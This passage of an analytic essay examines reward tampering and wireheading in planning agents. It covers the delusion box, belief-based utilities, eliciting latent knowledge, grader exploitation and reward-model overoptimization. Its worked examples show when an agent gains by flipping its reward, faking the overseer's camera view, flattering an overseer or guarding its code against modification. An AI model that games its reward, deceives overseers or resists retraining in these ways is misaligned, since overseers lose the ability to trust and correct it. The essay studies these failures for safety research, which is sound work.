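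Then, while exploring, the agent crosses the tile a few times and afterwards pushes a diamond and a rock into the goal area, which now brings a reward of 2 per step. Once the predictor has been fitted to these episodes, it scores the tampering plan at $6 \times 2 = 12$, and the agent heads for the tile. Even a poor fit can be enough, because the honest plan loses as soon as the predicted reward per step exceeds $8/6$, or about 1.33. The world model and the planning procedure haven't changed. The agent also still scores every future with its current predictor, which resembles current-RF optimisation, but that predictor already favours futures with a flipped weight.

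The early predictor rates tampering at 0, so a planner that always follows its best plan won't go to the tile in order to tamper. Those episodes have to come from random exploration, an accident or recordings of another agent. A little random exploration is enough in a grid five squares wide, but it is much less likely to produce the commands that encrypt a company's computers. A predictor built on a large language model might not need the episodes at all, because its training text contains many descriptions of people cheating on tests and scores. It could rate a tampering plan highly the first time the planner considers one.

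Designers could try leaving the tile's setting out of $x_t$, so that the predictor's only input is where the objects are. If half of the rocks in the data arrived after a flip, the predictor would average $+1$ and $-1$ and score every rock at 0. The tampering plan would then score 6, too low for the agent to choose it. If nearly all of the rocks arrived after a flip, the predictor would score rocks highly whether or not the agent had visited the tile, so the agent would skip the detour and push the rocks straight in. It would then get less reward than predicted, which is a mistake but not tampering. However, the designers have to know which parts of the state to withhold, and in some planners the training makes withholding them harder.

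### How current planners get their objective

MuZero is one of these. As *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes, its training reduces three errors at once: in the predicted policy, the predicted value and the predicted reward. The reward targets are the rewards the agent observed. All the parameters learn together, so MuZero's internal description of a position tends to keep whatever helps to predict reward, and in the grid the setting of the rock tile would help. Later variants keep this arrangement. In *OptionZero* (2025), which extends MuZero to plan with sequences of actions as single units, one network takes an internal state and an action and returns both the next internal state and the reward:

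$$s^{l},\, r^{l} = g_\theta(s^{l-1}, a^{l}).$$

The world model and the thing that scores its predictions are here two outputs of a single function.

Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began publishing in 2020, uses its world model to train a policy on imagined experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for an imagined trajectory as

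$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big).$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the next imagined state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on later imagined rewards rather than on the value estimate $V$. The agent has no reward formula to consult, so $\hat r_t$ is a prediction, and $V$ is trained on such predictions.

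Dreamer 4 separates its parts more cleanly than MuZero does. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), training starts with a world model that predicts video from actions. A second phase adds a policy and a reward model for particular tasks, and a third uses reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts to improve the policy, maximising the reward predicted by the learned model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which reproduces the system, describes a one-way barrier inside the network. The part that predicts reward can read everything, but the part that predicts the world can't read the reward part, so the world model's forecasts don't depend directly on the reward predictor's internal state. For many purposes this is a separated design, but the objective still comes from fitting reward, and the barrier doesn't affect whether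 that objective tracks diamonds or the output of the reward program.

The agent in *Perception into Imagination* (November 2026) takes this approach further. It trains its reward predictor on futures that its world model predicts several steps ahead without new observations, and this training updates only the predictor. This should make the predictor more reliable on imagined futures. As before, the training targets are the rewards that followed the agent's recorded actions.

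The argument concerns what happens when people apply the approach behind MuZero and Dreamer in settings where the agent can affect the channel that delivers its reward. It does not show that either system tampers with anything. Their developers mostly train them in games and simulators, where no action can affect that channel and the predicted reward agrees with the designers' formula. In Dreamer 4, the first reward model also learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it can only learn that tampering increases reward if someone in those recordings tampered.

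### Which concept gets the credit

A planner trained on reward may not end up planning to get reward. The system can be described as a planner and an update rule. The planner's world model is made of learned concepts, each with a learned score that raises or lowers the planner's rating of plans involving it. The update rule compares the planner's scores with the reward that arrives. If the planner had scored an outcome at 10 and the reward is $-5$, the rule lowers some scores. It selects them without interpreting the world model, using a simple method such as adjusting the scores of whichever concepts were active at the time.

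The whole system, including the rule, looks like a reward maximiser, but the planner inside it pursues whatever the rule has assigned value to, which could be almost anything that tends to accompany reward. When a person eats a good meal with friends, credit might go to the food, the friends, the restaurant or the pleasant feeling. The reward signal is one of many candidates, and it gets credit only if the world model contains a concept of it and that concept is active at the right moment. The planner will probably end up weakly attracted to the reward signal and more strongly attracted to other things. It would be the pure reward maximiser of the ten-step table only if its attraction to the reward signal outweighed all the others.

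In the grid, what the agent learns to value depends on the order of events. Suppose it learns to score diamonds highly before its world model includes the tiles. When it later discovers the tiles, its predictions of reward are already accurate, so the update rule has no error to correct and doesn't move credit from diamonds to the reward program. Suppose the agent then crosses the rock tile by accident and pushes in a diamond and a rock. It predicted a reward of 0 but received 2. The rule might raise the score of rocks, of the tile, or of a high reading in the reward program. Only the high reading fits both the old and new episodes, so a rule that fits the data closely will gradually favor it, while a crude rule might just raise the score of rocks.

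How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the system fits its data. A small correction after a rare event may well miss the reward signal, but a large network that trains repeatedly on the same episodes until its errors are small is less likely to miss it. On this account, the system may learn that tampering increases reward but is not certain to, and the odds rise as its predictions improve.

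A related disagreement is about whether a planner that judges plans by its *present* value function will automatically reject tampering. It will if the function scores variables in the world model that describe the task, but not if the function approximates the sum of future rewards. A planner can have either kind. If a cleaning robot's value function measures how much rubbish is lying on the floor, a plan to cover the camera scores badly because the world model predicts that the rubbish will still be there. Ordinary learners also choose actions by their present value estimates. Q-learning does so at every step, but its estimates approximate the sum of future rewards, so a Q-learner in the grid still learns to visit the tile.

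Designers could push towards the first kind in a few ways. If they could find the concept of the reward signal inside the world model, they could hold its score at zero. They could also split the objective into two layers. Learned estimates would predict narrow facts about a plan, such as how much food it will bring, and a short formula would turn these estimates into a score. Hunger in animals may work roughly like this, with the same estimate of food counting for a plan before a meal and against it afterwards. Engineers can read the formula and change it immediately. In the grid, the formula would hold the $+1$ and the $-1$, and the learned part would only count diamonds and rocks. Flipping the tile would then gain the agent nothing, because its plans would no longer depend on what the reward program outputs. The agent could still score well by making the learned part miscount.

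### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied that possibility in general form with their delusion box. The environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into what the agent receives, $o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$. The function $d$ initially leaves the observation unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a program for $d$. An agent whose objective is to see a goal area full of diamonds can write a program that produces that observation.

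For an agent that maximises received reward, the calculation is short. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to there being a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box brings a reward of 1 whenever the box exists, so this option is worth more than $P$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

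$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects to average 0.5 from honest work switches once it is two-thirds sure of the box. An agent that expects to average 0.9 switches once it is about 91% sure. A higher average from honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent as sure as it needs to be.

Their goal-seeking agent matters more for the case for separation because it receives no reward signal. Its own utility function assigns value once, when the goal is reached, and that value halves with every step of delay. No one can sway this agent with a larger reward, but it still uses the box because its utility function takes observations as input. Suppose three suitable observations in a row would count as success, while really achieving the goal takes ten steps. If the agent gives the box probability $P$, faking success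 is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$ and really achieving the goal is worth at most $2^{-10}$. Faking therefore has the higher expected utility once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence that is trivial to predict. Ring and Orseau remark that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose safeguard protects the utility function, wouldn't prevent any of this.

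In a second set-up, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Once an agent has programmed the box to deliver the maximum reward, its only remaining risk is being altered so that it no longer does this. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simple case of this kind, the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. They present these results as statements with supporting arguments rather than as theorems. If they are right, an agent with complete control of its inputs has a strong reason to care about anyone who could modify it.

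### Scoring beliefs instead of observations

Hibbard's proposal, to score the agent's beliefs about the world, answers the goal-seeking agent directly. In *Model-based Utility Functions* the agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the hidden courses of events that could lie behind that history. The utility function $u_q$ scores each of them, and the model weights them by probability. A picture in front of the camera changes what the agent sees, but the agent knows that it put the picture there, since $h$ includes its actions. The picture therefore shouldn't make the model assign a higher probability to a diamond in the goal area.

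The paper supports this with two small worked examples. In the first, the agent can directly observe a switch that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action correctly predicted the switch. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. With the delusion box permanently on, it can't see the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In the second, the agent has to use two variables it observes directly to infer a third that it doesn't. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of disruption, which makes old observations less reliable, so this agent also leaves the box off.

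The examples favour the proposal somewhat. In both, the agent scores by knowing something it can't change, so all it has to do is observe the world. But an agent that moves diamonds needs to observe only as much as helps it move them. Once the diamond is safely in place, the agent might lose nothing by covering its lens, though it wouldn't gain anything either. Hibbard accepts something similar for a fully predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer benefits from observing. He also says that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

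Everitt and Hutter supply part of the missing generality with diagrams. Let $\Theta^O$ stand for the relation between the world and the observation, including any pictures stuck to the lens. An agent whose reward depends on observations may have an incentive to tamper because of the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

A second path, from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward, counteracts the first, because an agent that corrupts its camera can't see where it is going and can lose later reward. This deters the agent only while it shares a camera with the reward function. If the reward function has its own camera, as an overseer's monitoring system would, the agent can corrupt that one without affecting its own view.

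Applying the trick from current-RF optimisation here would mean having the agent evaluate all predicted futures through the camera as it is now. Everitt and Hutter explain that this is harder because, although designers can give the agent its reward program, the relation between the world and a camera image is complicated and nobody has a program for it.

Another solution is a reward function that takes the entire history of actions and observations as input. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it acts that way. In the grid, such a function would reward an agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. This proves that a solution exists, but anyone able to write that function could have programmed the steps directly.

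Belief-based rewards are more practical. Two results about them assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the world model is private, in the same sense as the objective in current-RF optimisation. Under these assumptions, a TI-considering agent may have an incentive to preserve its current world model, because a retrained one could encode beliefs differently and misdirect its later actions. This matters to an overseer who wants to retrain the model. Under the same assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its later world models.

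An agent scored on its beliefs instead of its observations might tamper with its beliefs instead. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) raise this worry in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. ("Wireheading" is a common name for an agent corrupting its own reward process, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through an electrode.) Their example is a cleaning agent that earns more reward the more order it believes there is. The belief is stored in memory, so an agent that can edit its memory could write in the belief that earns the most reward. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that always returns that belief.

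Everitt and Hutter reply that their agents have no such incentive, because they choose plans using their current beliefs about future states. Such an agent predicts that a plan to edit its memory will leave the room dirty, whatever its later self will believe. The two papers describe different agents. In Majha and colleagues' equations, the reward at step $t$ depends on the agent's belief at step $t$, so an agent that maximises the sum of those rewards gains by editing its later beliefs. Everitt and Hutter's agent scores predicted states instead. A designer who wanted belief-based rewards could build either kind of agent, and a MuZero-style planner that learns to predict its future belief-based rewards would be vulnerable.

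Majha and colleagues also ran simulations, though not of beliefs. Their agents approximate AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent with unlimited computing power, by searching a tree of possible futures in grids between 7 and 20 squares wide. One tile replaces the reward signal with the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. Other versions of the tile replace the reward function, the observations or the process that produces them. Agents with a short planning horizon sometimes failed to use the tile, but those with a long enough horizon consistently used it. The agents plan with explicit world models, so the result is direct evidence that a world model alone gives no protection. The simulations don't test the scoring rules that are supposed to provide that protection.

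In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that his proposal needs an accurate world model. He doesn't think this counts against it, since an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. That seems fair for gross errors, but a model can be accurate enough to drive a car or run an office and still leave its designers unsure which part of it represents the thing they care about.

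### Finding the diamond inside the model

John Wentworth named this difficulty the pointers problem in 2020. People care about things in their own understanding of the world, such as diamonds or a friend's health, and rarely about camera images or the positions of atoms. To give an AI system an objective about diamonds, someone has to point to what in its world model corresponds to a diamond. The model may spread that information across thousands of numbers, use different categories than people do, or contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

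Hibbard saw that his proposal needed a step of this kind. In it, designers write specifications in text, pictures or formulas, and an algorithm matches them to structures in the learned model. A specification might read "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. Hibbard assumes the matching algorithm exists. In the worked example with an unobserved variable, the specification refers to the variable the agent can't observe. The match is unambiguous because the learned model has exactly one such variable.

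In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter describe what a bad match would look like in the grid. The agent's world model has to represent both the real diamond and the fake ones on the lens, because both affect what it will see next. Nothing guarantees a clear boundary between the two. If the objective attached to "diamond-like thing in the goal area", the agent would again have an incentive to use the fakes, even though its objective nominally scores beliefs.

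Robotics researchers have since built objectives that work on the internal states of learned models. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model, and rewards imagined states using a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the task is complete. The encoder is frozen, so the internal states can't change meaning and leave the classifier misreading them, as happened in Everitt and Hutter's example of the retrained model. An imagined rollout ends once the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident, which stops the policy from collecting reward after the task is done. This design comes close to the belief-based objective that Hibbard had in mind. *Dream to Remember* doesn't train such a reward model for a second world model, because that world model isn't accurate enough to optimise a policy inside it.

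*Perception into Imagination* instead gives the reward predictor an explicit list of where the targets are, along with the network's own features. A landmark detector and a system that tracks the agent's own movement maintain the list. The designers know what the entries mean, which solves part of the pointers problem for simple navigation. But the predictor learns from received reward, so it could come to rely on anything in the other features that predicts reward better than the list does.

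In both cases someone still has to label when the task is done, and several objectives can fit those labels equally well. Suppose the designers of the grid's agent fit an objective only to honest episodes, in which the overseer watched through a camera, nobody touched a tile, and the goal area contained exactly what it appeared to contain. At least three objectives fit these episodes perfectly. We can compare how they score the honest plan, the tampering plan, and a new plan in which the agent spends one step placing a picture of a diamond in front of the overseer's camera and then does nothing for nine steps.

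| What the fitted objective tracks | Honest plan | Flip the rock weight, deliver a diamond and a rock | Fake the overseer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds minus rocks in the goal area | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the reward program | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Diamonds minus rocks, as the overseer believes | 8 | 0 | 9 |

More honest episodes won't distinguish the objectives in the three rows, because all three agree on every such episode. The objective that training produces then depends on which one is easiest for the network to learn. In a toy grid, that may well be the objective of getting real diamonds, but nothing in the data ensures it.

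The third row matters most for an overseer. Rating has ended and no one will update the objective again, so the agent can't earn a better rating by pleasing anyone. It still has an incentive to deceive the overseer, because its objective scores a state that includes the overseer's beliefs.

The Alignment Research Center described a similar problem in 2021, called "eliciting latent knowledge". In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its world model may contain the information that a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing image for the cameras. Developers train a second component to answer questions from the world model, using cases where people know the right answer. The component can do well in training either by reporting what the world model contains or by working out what a person looking at the cameras would conclude. Both methods give the same answer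 in every case that people have labelled correctly from the footage.

Developers can add cases in which they fool the cameras and label the result truthfully. That would lower the score of the picture trick in the third row, and of any other trick they have thought of. It also pushes the training somewhat towards the first row, though how far this carries over to unfamiliar tricks is an empirical question. A planner with a better world model than its overseer's can consider plans whose deception the overseer would never detect, and nobody can label those plans correctly.

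## The case that planning against a learned objective invites exploitation

A learned objective can score almost every plan accurately and still be dangerous to plan with. A planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the objective overrates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose an overrated one. On this view, separation can make this problem worse, because a factored agent searches for high-scoring plans every time it acts.

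Suppose a thousand plans for the grid are each worth 8, and the learned objective scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If the planner compares 10 plans, the highest-scoring one will score about 9.5 on average. With 100 plans it will score about 10.5, and with all 1,000 about 11.2, though it is still worth only 8. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006.

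Errors like these grow slowly and tend to make results disappointing rather than disastrous. But suppose that one plan in a million makes the objective return 1,000. A planner that considers three plans at random has a 3 in a million chance of finding such a plan. A planner that considers a million has a 63 per cent chance, and if it finds one, it will prefer it to every ordinary plan. A planner that understands how the objective works can find such a plan without relying on chance.

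### Turner's argument

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, build an argument on this against a whole family of designs. In these designs an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" rates them. The grader might be a formula, a reward model or a simulated person. A factored agent fits the description, with its planner as the actor and its objective as the grader. The argument runs roughly as follows:

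1. If training goes as intended, the actor's only goal is a high rating.
2. Any grader that people can build will overrate some plans.
3. In a rich environment, the actor can propose so many plans that some of the overrated ones are among them.
4. A capable actor will find those plans, because nothing else scores as well.
5. So the agent will carry out a plan that fools the grader instead of one that does the task.

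The argument depends mainly on the claim about graders. In a follow-up essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) estimates a probability of about 95 per cent that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These are personal estimates, which the essays support with thought experiments. The number of possible plans depends on the setting. With five possible actions per step, there are about 10 million ten-step plans and 95 trillion twenty-step plans. Turner accepts that the problem should be fairly mild when an agent has only a few possible actions.

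In the main thought experiment, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about those things or about how she would rate his plans. At first both versions of the child behave alike. Then the child who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher. Once he is much smarter, he finds that planning to scribble certain runes on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The child who cares about working hard and behaving well has no reason to look for such a plan.

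The argument applies to current-RF optimisation too. The child judges every future with his *present* model of his mother and never alters that model, and Turner says explicitly that evaluating futures with the present objective doesn't escape the problem. Suppose the agent in the grid has a learned objective that counts three rocks in a row as five diamonds. A plan that spends seven steps arranging the rocks and then leaves them in the goal area for three steps scores $3 \times 5 = 15$, against 8 for the honest plan. The user values the result at $-9$. Both scoring rules give the same wrong answer because no tile has flipped.

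A grader that gives 1 to a single, exactly specified plan and 0 to everything else is an exception, because it can't be fooled. Turner conceded this and narrowed the claim to say that nobody knows how to design an agent that searches all plans, picks one its designers could not have specified themselves, and does what they wanted. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it only describes what people don't know how to do, which is far from proving that it's impossible.

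### What the critics replied

Rohin Shah, replying to *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, accepts that agents may trick their graders but disputes the conclusion. He argues that any capable AI system carries out plans that some process has strongly selected, and that the results may be bad if the selection is slightly off target, whether the target is a grader's rating or a value inside the agent. A mother who tries to raise a child to value hard work might instead get one who values *challenging* work, and who takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah asks why instilling the right value should be easier than building a good grader.

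Turner answers that the two failures differ. An agent with imperfect values might still do a lot of good, as people do, but an agent that pursues ratings goes wrong even if its designers build exactly the agent they intended. That seems right when the grader has serious flaws, but it compares a flawed grader with values that are nearly right, and it leaves open Shah's question about how to get those values.

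Turner also thinks that sensible agents don't search all plans. People usually consider two or three, and a reflective agent would avoid lines of thought likely to fool it. Shah replies that this only moves the question to how the agent came up with those two or three, since they are presumably not random. Wei Dai, commenting on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, points out that people search this way and still fall into cults and crazy ideologies, some of which they invent themselves. Dai adds that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and worries that an AI that searches less will lose to one that searches more. Turner thinks the reverse, because an agent that considers every plan must spend effort defending its own judgement against the worst of them.

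This dispute is only partly about separation. The child who values hard work also has a world model and chooses plans by their predicted outcomes. Turner objects to combining a fallible evaluator with a search that treats the evaluator's output as the goal. A factored planner with a learned objective and a lot of computing power is a clear case of that combination.

### Errors in the world model

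The world model can also be wrong, and choosing a plan because of its errors is called model exploitation. Suppose the agent in the grid has the exact reward formula, but its world model wrongly predicts that a diamond pushed against a certain wall will pass through into the goal area. This shortcut takes one step, so the planner scores it at 9 and prefers it to the honest plan. In reality the diamond doesn't move and the plan earns nothing.

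*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by reversed rankings. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the world follows transition model $\mathcal T$. Two transition models $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$, such as the real one and the learned one, are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

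The definition copies one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, with transition models in place of reward functions.

The first result covers non-stationary policies, whose choice of action can depend on the time step as well as the state. If the agent may use any such policy, any two transition models that rank policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them assigns every policy the same value. The paper then proves the same for much smaller sets of policies, including all stationary policies and all policies within a fixed distance of the best one. The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two models rank all policies the same way.

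The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If two models rank policies differently but don't reverse any pair, they can differ only over ties, and the theorem excludes only this case. A model with wrong probabilities isn't exploitable if it still ranks policies correctly. If its ranking is wrong, it must reverse at least one pair, but the two policies in that pair may be almost equally good.

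If an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, then under mild conditions there is always a different, non-trivial reward function that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies on the list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions don't guarantee such an alternative for world models, even after excluding tasks in which transitions don't affect value. This is because a policy's value is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. Some finite lists may still be safe, but nobody has found a simple test to identify them.

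The paper's positive result tolerates small reversals. Call two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if each prefers a different policy of some pair by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action (0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap). Then no pair is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, is at most

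$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 1$, the most reward a single step can bring, the safe horizon is 11 steps with $\delta = 0.01$ and 101 steps with $\delta = 0.0001$. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

$\delta$ measures the model's worst error anywhere. The model that sends a diamond through a wall assigns probability 1 to something that never happens, so $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, hardly more than a single step. A large learned model probably contains some error of this kind, so the formula is more useful for explaining how errors compound than for certifying safety. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent sees the whole state.

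Errors in the world model are easier to correct than errors in the objective because the agent can discover them by acting. An agent that tries the shortcut sees that the diamond hasn't moved and can correct its model, but if it arranges three rocks in a row, the flawed objective still assigns a high score.

### Repairing the model with human judgements

An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't correct its model by trying things out. The usual remedy is pessimism: designers penalise plans that go where the model is uncertain, or keep the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings. This limits what the agent can learn to do. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to repair the model instead. A person compares two imagined sequences of events and picks the more physically realistic one. Training then adjusts the world model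 $\hat{\mathcal T}_\theta$ so that it assigns the preferred sequence a higher likelihood:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \text{logistic}\big(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0) - \ell_\theta(\sigma^1)\big), \qquad \ell_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{\mathcal T}_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The wording of the question matters. Someone asked which sequence does the task better may choose the one that goes through the wall because it arrives sooner, and a reward model fitted to that answer would reinforce the exploit.

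Learning a model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match training directly on a thousand observed transitions, and the answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, not from people. To reduce the number of comparisons, RENEW starts from a trained model and asks mostly about states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. With 1,600 comparisons in a maze ten squares wide, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when states were chosen uniformly. In a maze twenty squares wide, the gain was smaller, from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent. In Sokoban, after 100,000 comparisons, uniform questions made the model worse, while RENEW's questions reduced its error by about a third.

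These results measure the model's accuracy and uncertainty, not how often a planner exploits it. The method also lets the overseer's feedback shape the world model as well as the objective. In RENEW the imagined sequences use random actions, so the planner doesn't choose what people see. Asking people about the plans the planner ranks highest would find exploits faster, but it would let the planner's choices affect the feedback.

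### Trained policies exploit reward models too

If exploitation came only from planning, an end-to-end policy would avoid it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested something close to this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy using either best-of-$n$ search, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning, which uses the proxy's scores to train the language model itself. Neither method uses a world model, but best-of-$n$ searches against a stored objective at run time, while reinforcement learning produces an end-to-end policy.

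Both methods exploited the proxy. Its score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and the original language model, a measure of how far its answers have shifted. The stand-in's score followed these curves closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d).$$

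The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ describe the early gain, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ describe how quickly exploitation reduces that gain. Reinforcement learning had to move the language model much further from its starting point to improve the answers or to make them worse. Larger proxies were less prone to exploitation.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere and tested remedies. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used several reward models to score answers conservatively. In a similar set-up, this almost eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-$n$ and reduced it for reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), however, found in *Helping or Herding?* that the members of an ensemble often shared the same errors, which policies continued to exploit. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation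 even in methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model.

So removing the stored objective doesn't remove the exploitation. One reason, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), is that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper supplies the signal the system is optimised for, and less likely when the system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. Reward models supply that signal to planners and to policies in training.

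Separation changes when an agent can find exploits. After training, a policy repeats, or generalises from, any exploits that earned reward during training, whereas a planner can find a new exploit after deployment, in a situation nobody tested. But designers who discover an exploit can change a planner's next choice by correcting its objective, while a trained policy will keep using the exploit until they retrain it.

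### Limiting the search

Designers can make a planner less likely to choose plans that its evaluators score very differently. Suppose three objectives, trained from different starting points, score the plan with three rocks in a row at 15, $-9$ and $-9$, and all score the honest plan at 8. A planner that uses the lowest or average score delivers the diamond, unless all three objectives wrongly score the rocks as diamonds. A Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse discounts unusually high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, but Turner and Baker point out that a wide search will also seek out any mistakes in the uncertainty estimates.

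A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016, limits the search directly. It picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of some ordinary distribution of plans, such as the plans people would make. If one ordinary plan in a million exploits the objective, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan, however high its score. Turner and Baker ask where the ordinary distribution would come from and where to set the cut-off. There may be decent answers for familiar tasks, but when no one has done a task before, the ordinary plans may not include any that work.

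A shorter planning horizon reduces the number of available plans and gives model errors less time to compound. It helps less when a single action can do a lot, as when an agent writes three paragraphs to its overseer rather than moving one square. Turner expects capable agents to find damaging paragraphs.

### When exploiting an error becomes influencing the overseer

None of the exploits in the grid so far has affected a person. One commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* objected that the essay conflates graders that exist in the world, where the agent's actions can affect them, with graders that only score plans inside the agent's head. The commenter saw no connection between fooling the internal kind and taking dangerous actions. Turner replied that the essay concerns the internal kind, and that real-world plans are harder to grade than video game moves because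 so much more can happen in them.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive distinguishes exploiting an error in the learned objective from having an incentive to influence the overseer. An agent has such an incentive over the overseer's judgement if its expected score would change when that judgement is held at what it would have been under some other decision. If the agent arranges three rocks to score well on its learned objective, the plan still scores 15 whatever the overseer thinks, so the agent has exploited an error but has no incentive to influence anyone. The same holds for one of Turner and Baker's more extreme examples, in which simulated people spend 5,000 years rating a plan that impairs their thinking, because the people it harms are inside the calculation.

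Now let the overseer read each plan and rate it before the agent acts, and let that rating be the agent's score. The diagram has the path

$$\text{proposed plan} \to \text{overseer's judgement} \to \text{rating},$$

and the plan's wording becomes a means of influence. Suppose an honest description of the diamond plan earns a rating of 8, and a flattering description of the same moves earns 9. With the overseer's judgement held at what the honest description would have produced, the score falls back to 8, so the agent has an incentive to influence that judgement. It hasn't touched a tile, a camera or a stored rating, and it hasn't yet carried out any part of the plan. The path alone doesn't show that the influence is bad, however, because a clear and truthful explanation works along the same path.

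Many systems would combine these arrangements. A planner would search against a learned model of the overseer, and then a real person would approve or reject the winning plan. If the planner's score comes only from the model, the planner has no incentive to change the person's mind, but its plans may still do so. With a crude model, the winning plans will often be nonsense that a person rejects on sight. A more accurate model has fewer errors, and more of the weaknesses that remain are ones the overseer shares. Plans that exploit those shared weaknesses are the most likely to persuade the real person. If the person's approval also counts towards the score, the planner also has an incentive to change the person's mind.

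## The case that capable end-to-end policies are not a different kind of agent

An end-to-end policy has no separately stored world model, but it may have learned one in training, because doing well at a hard enough task may require predicting where actions lead. If capable policies predict and plan internally, they may share the dangers and protections of planners, and the choice between the two designs would matter less as agents improve. There is good evidence that some policies learn world models, but much less about what objectives they learn, which an overseer has more reason to care about.

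### Getting a world model out of a policy

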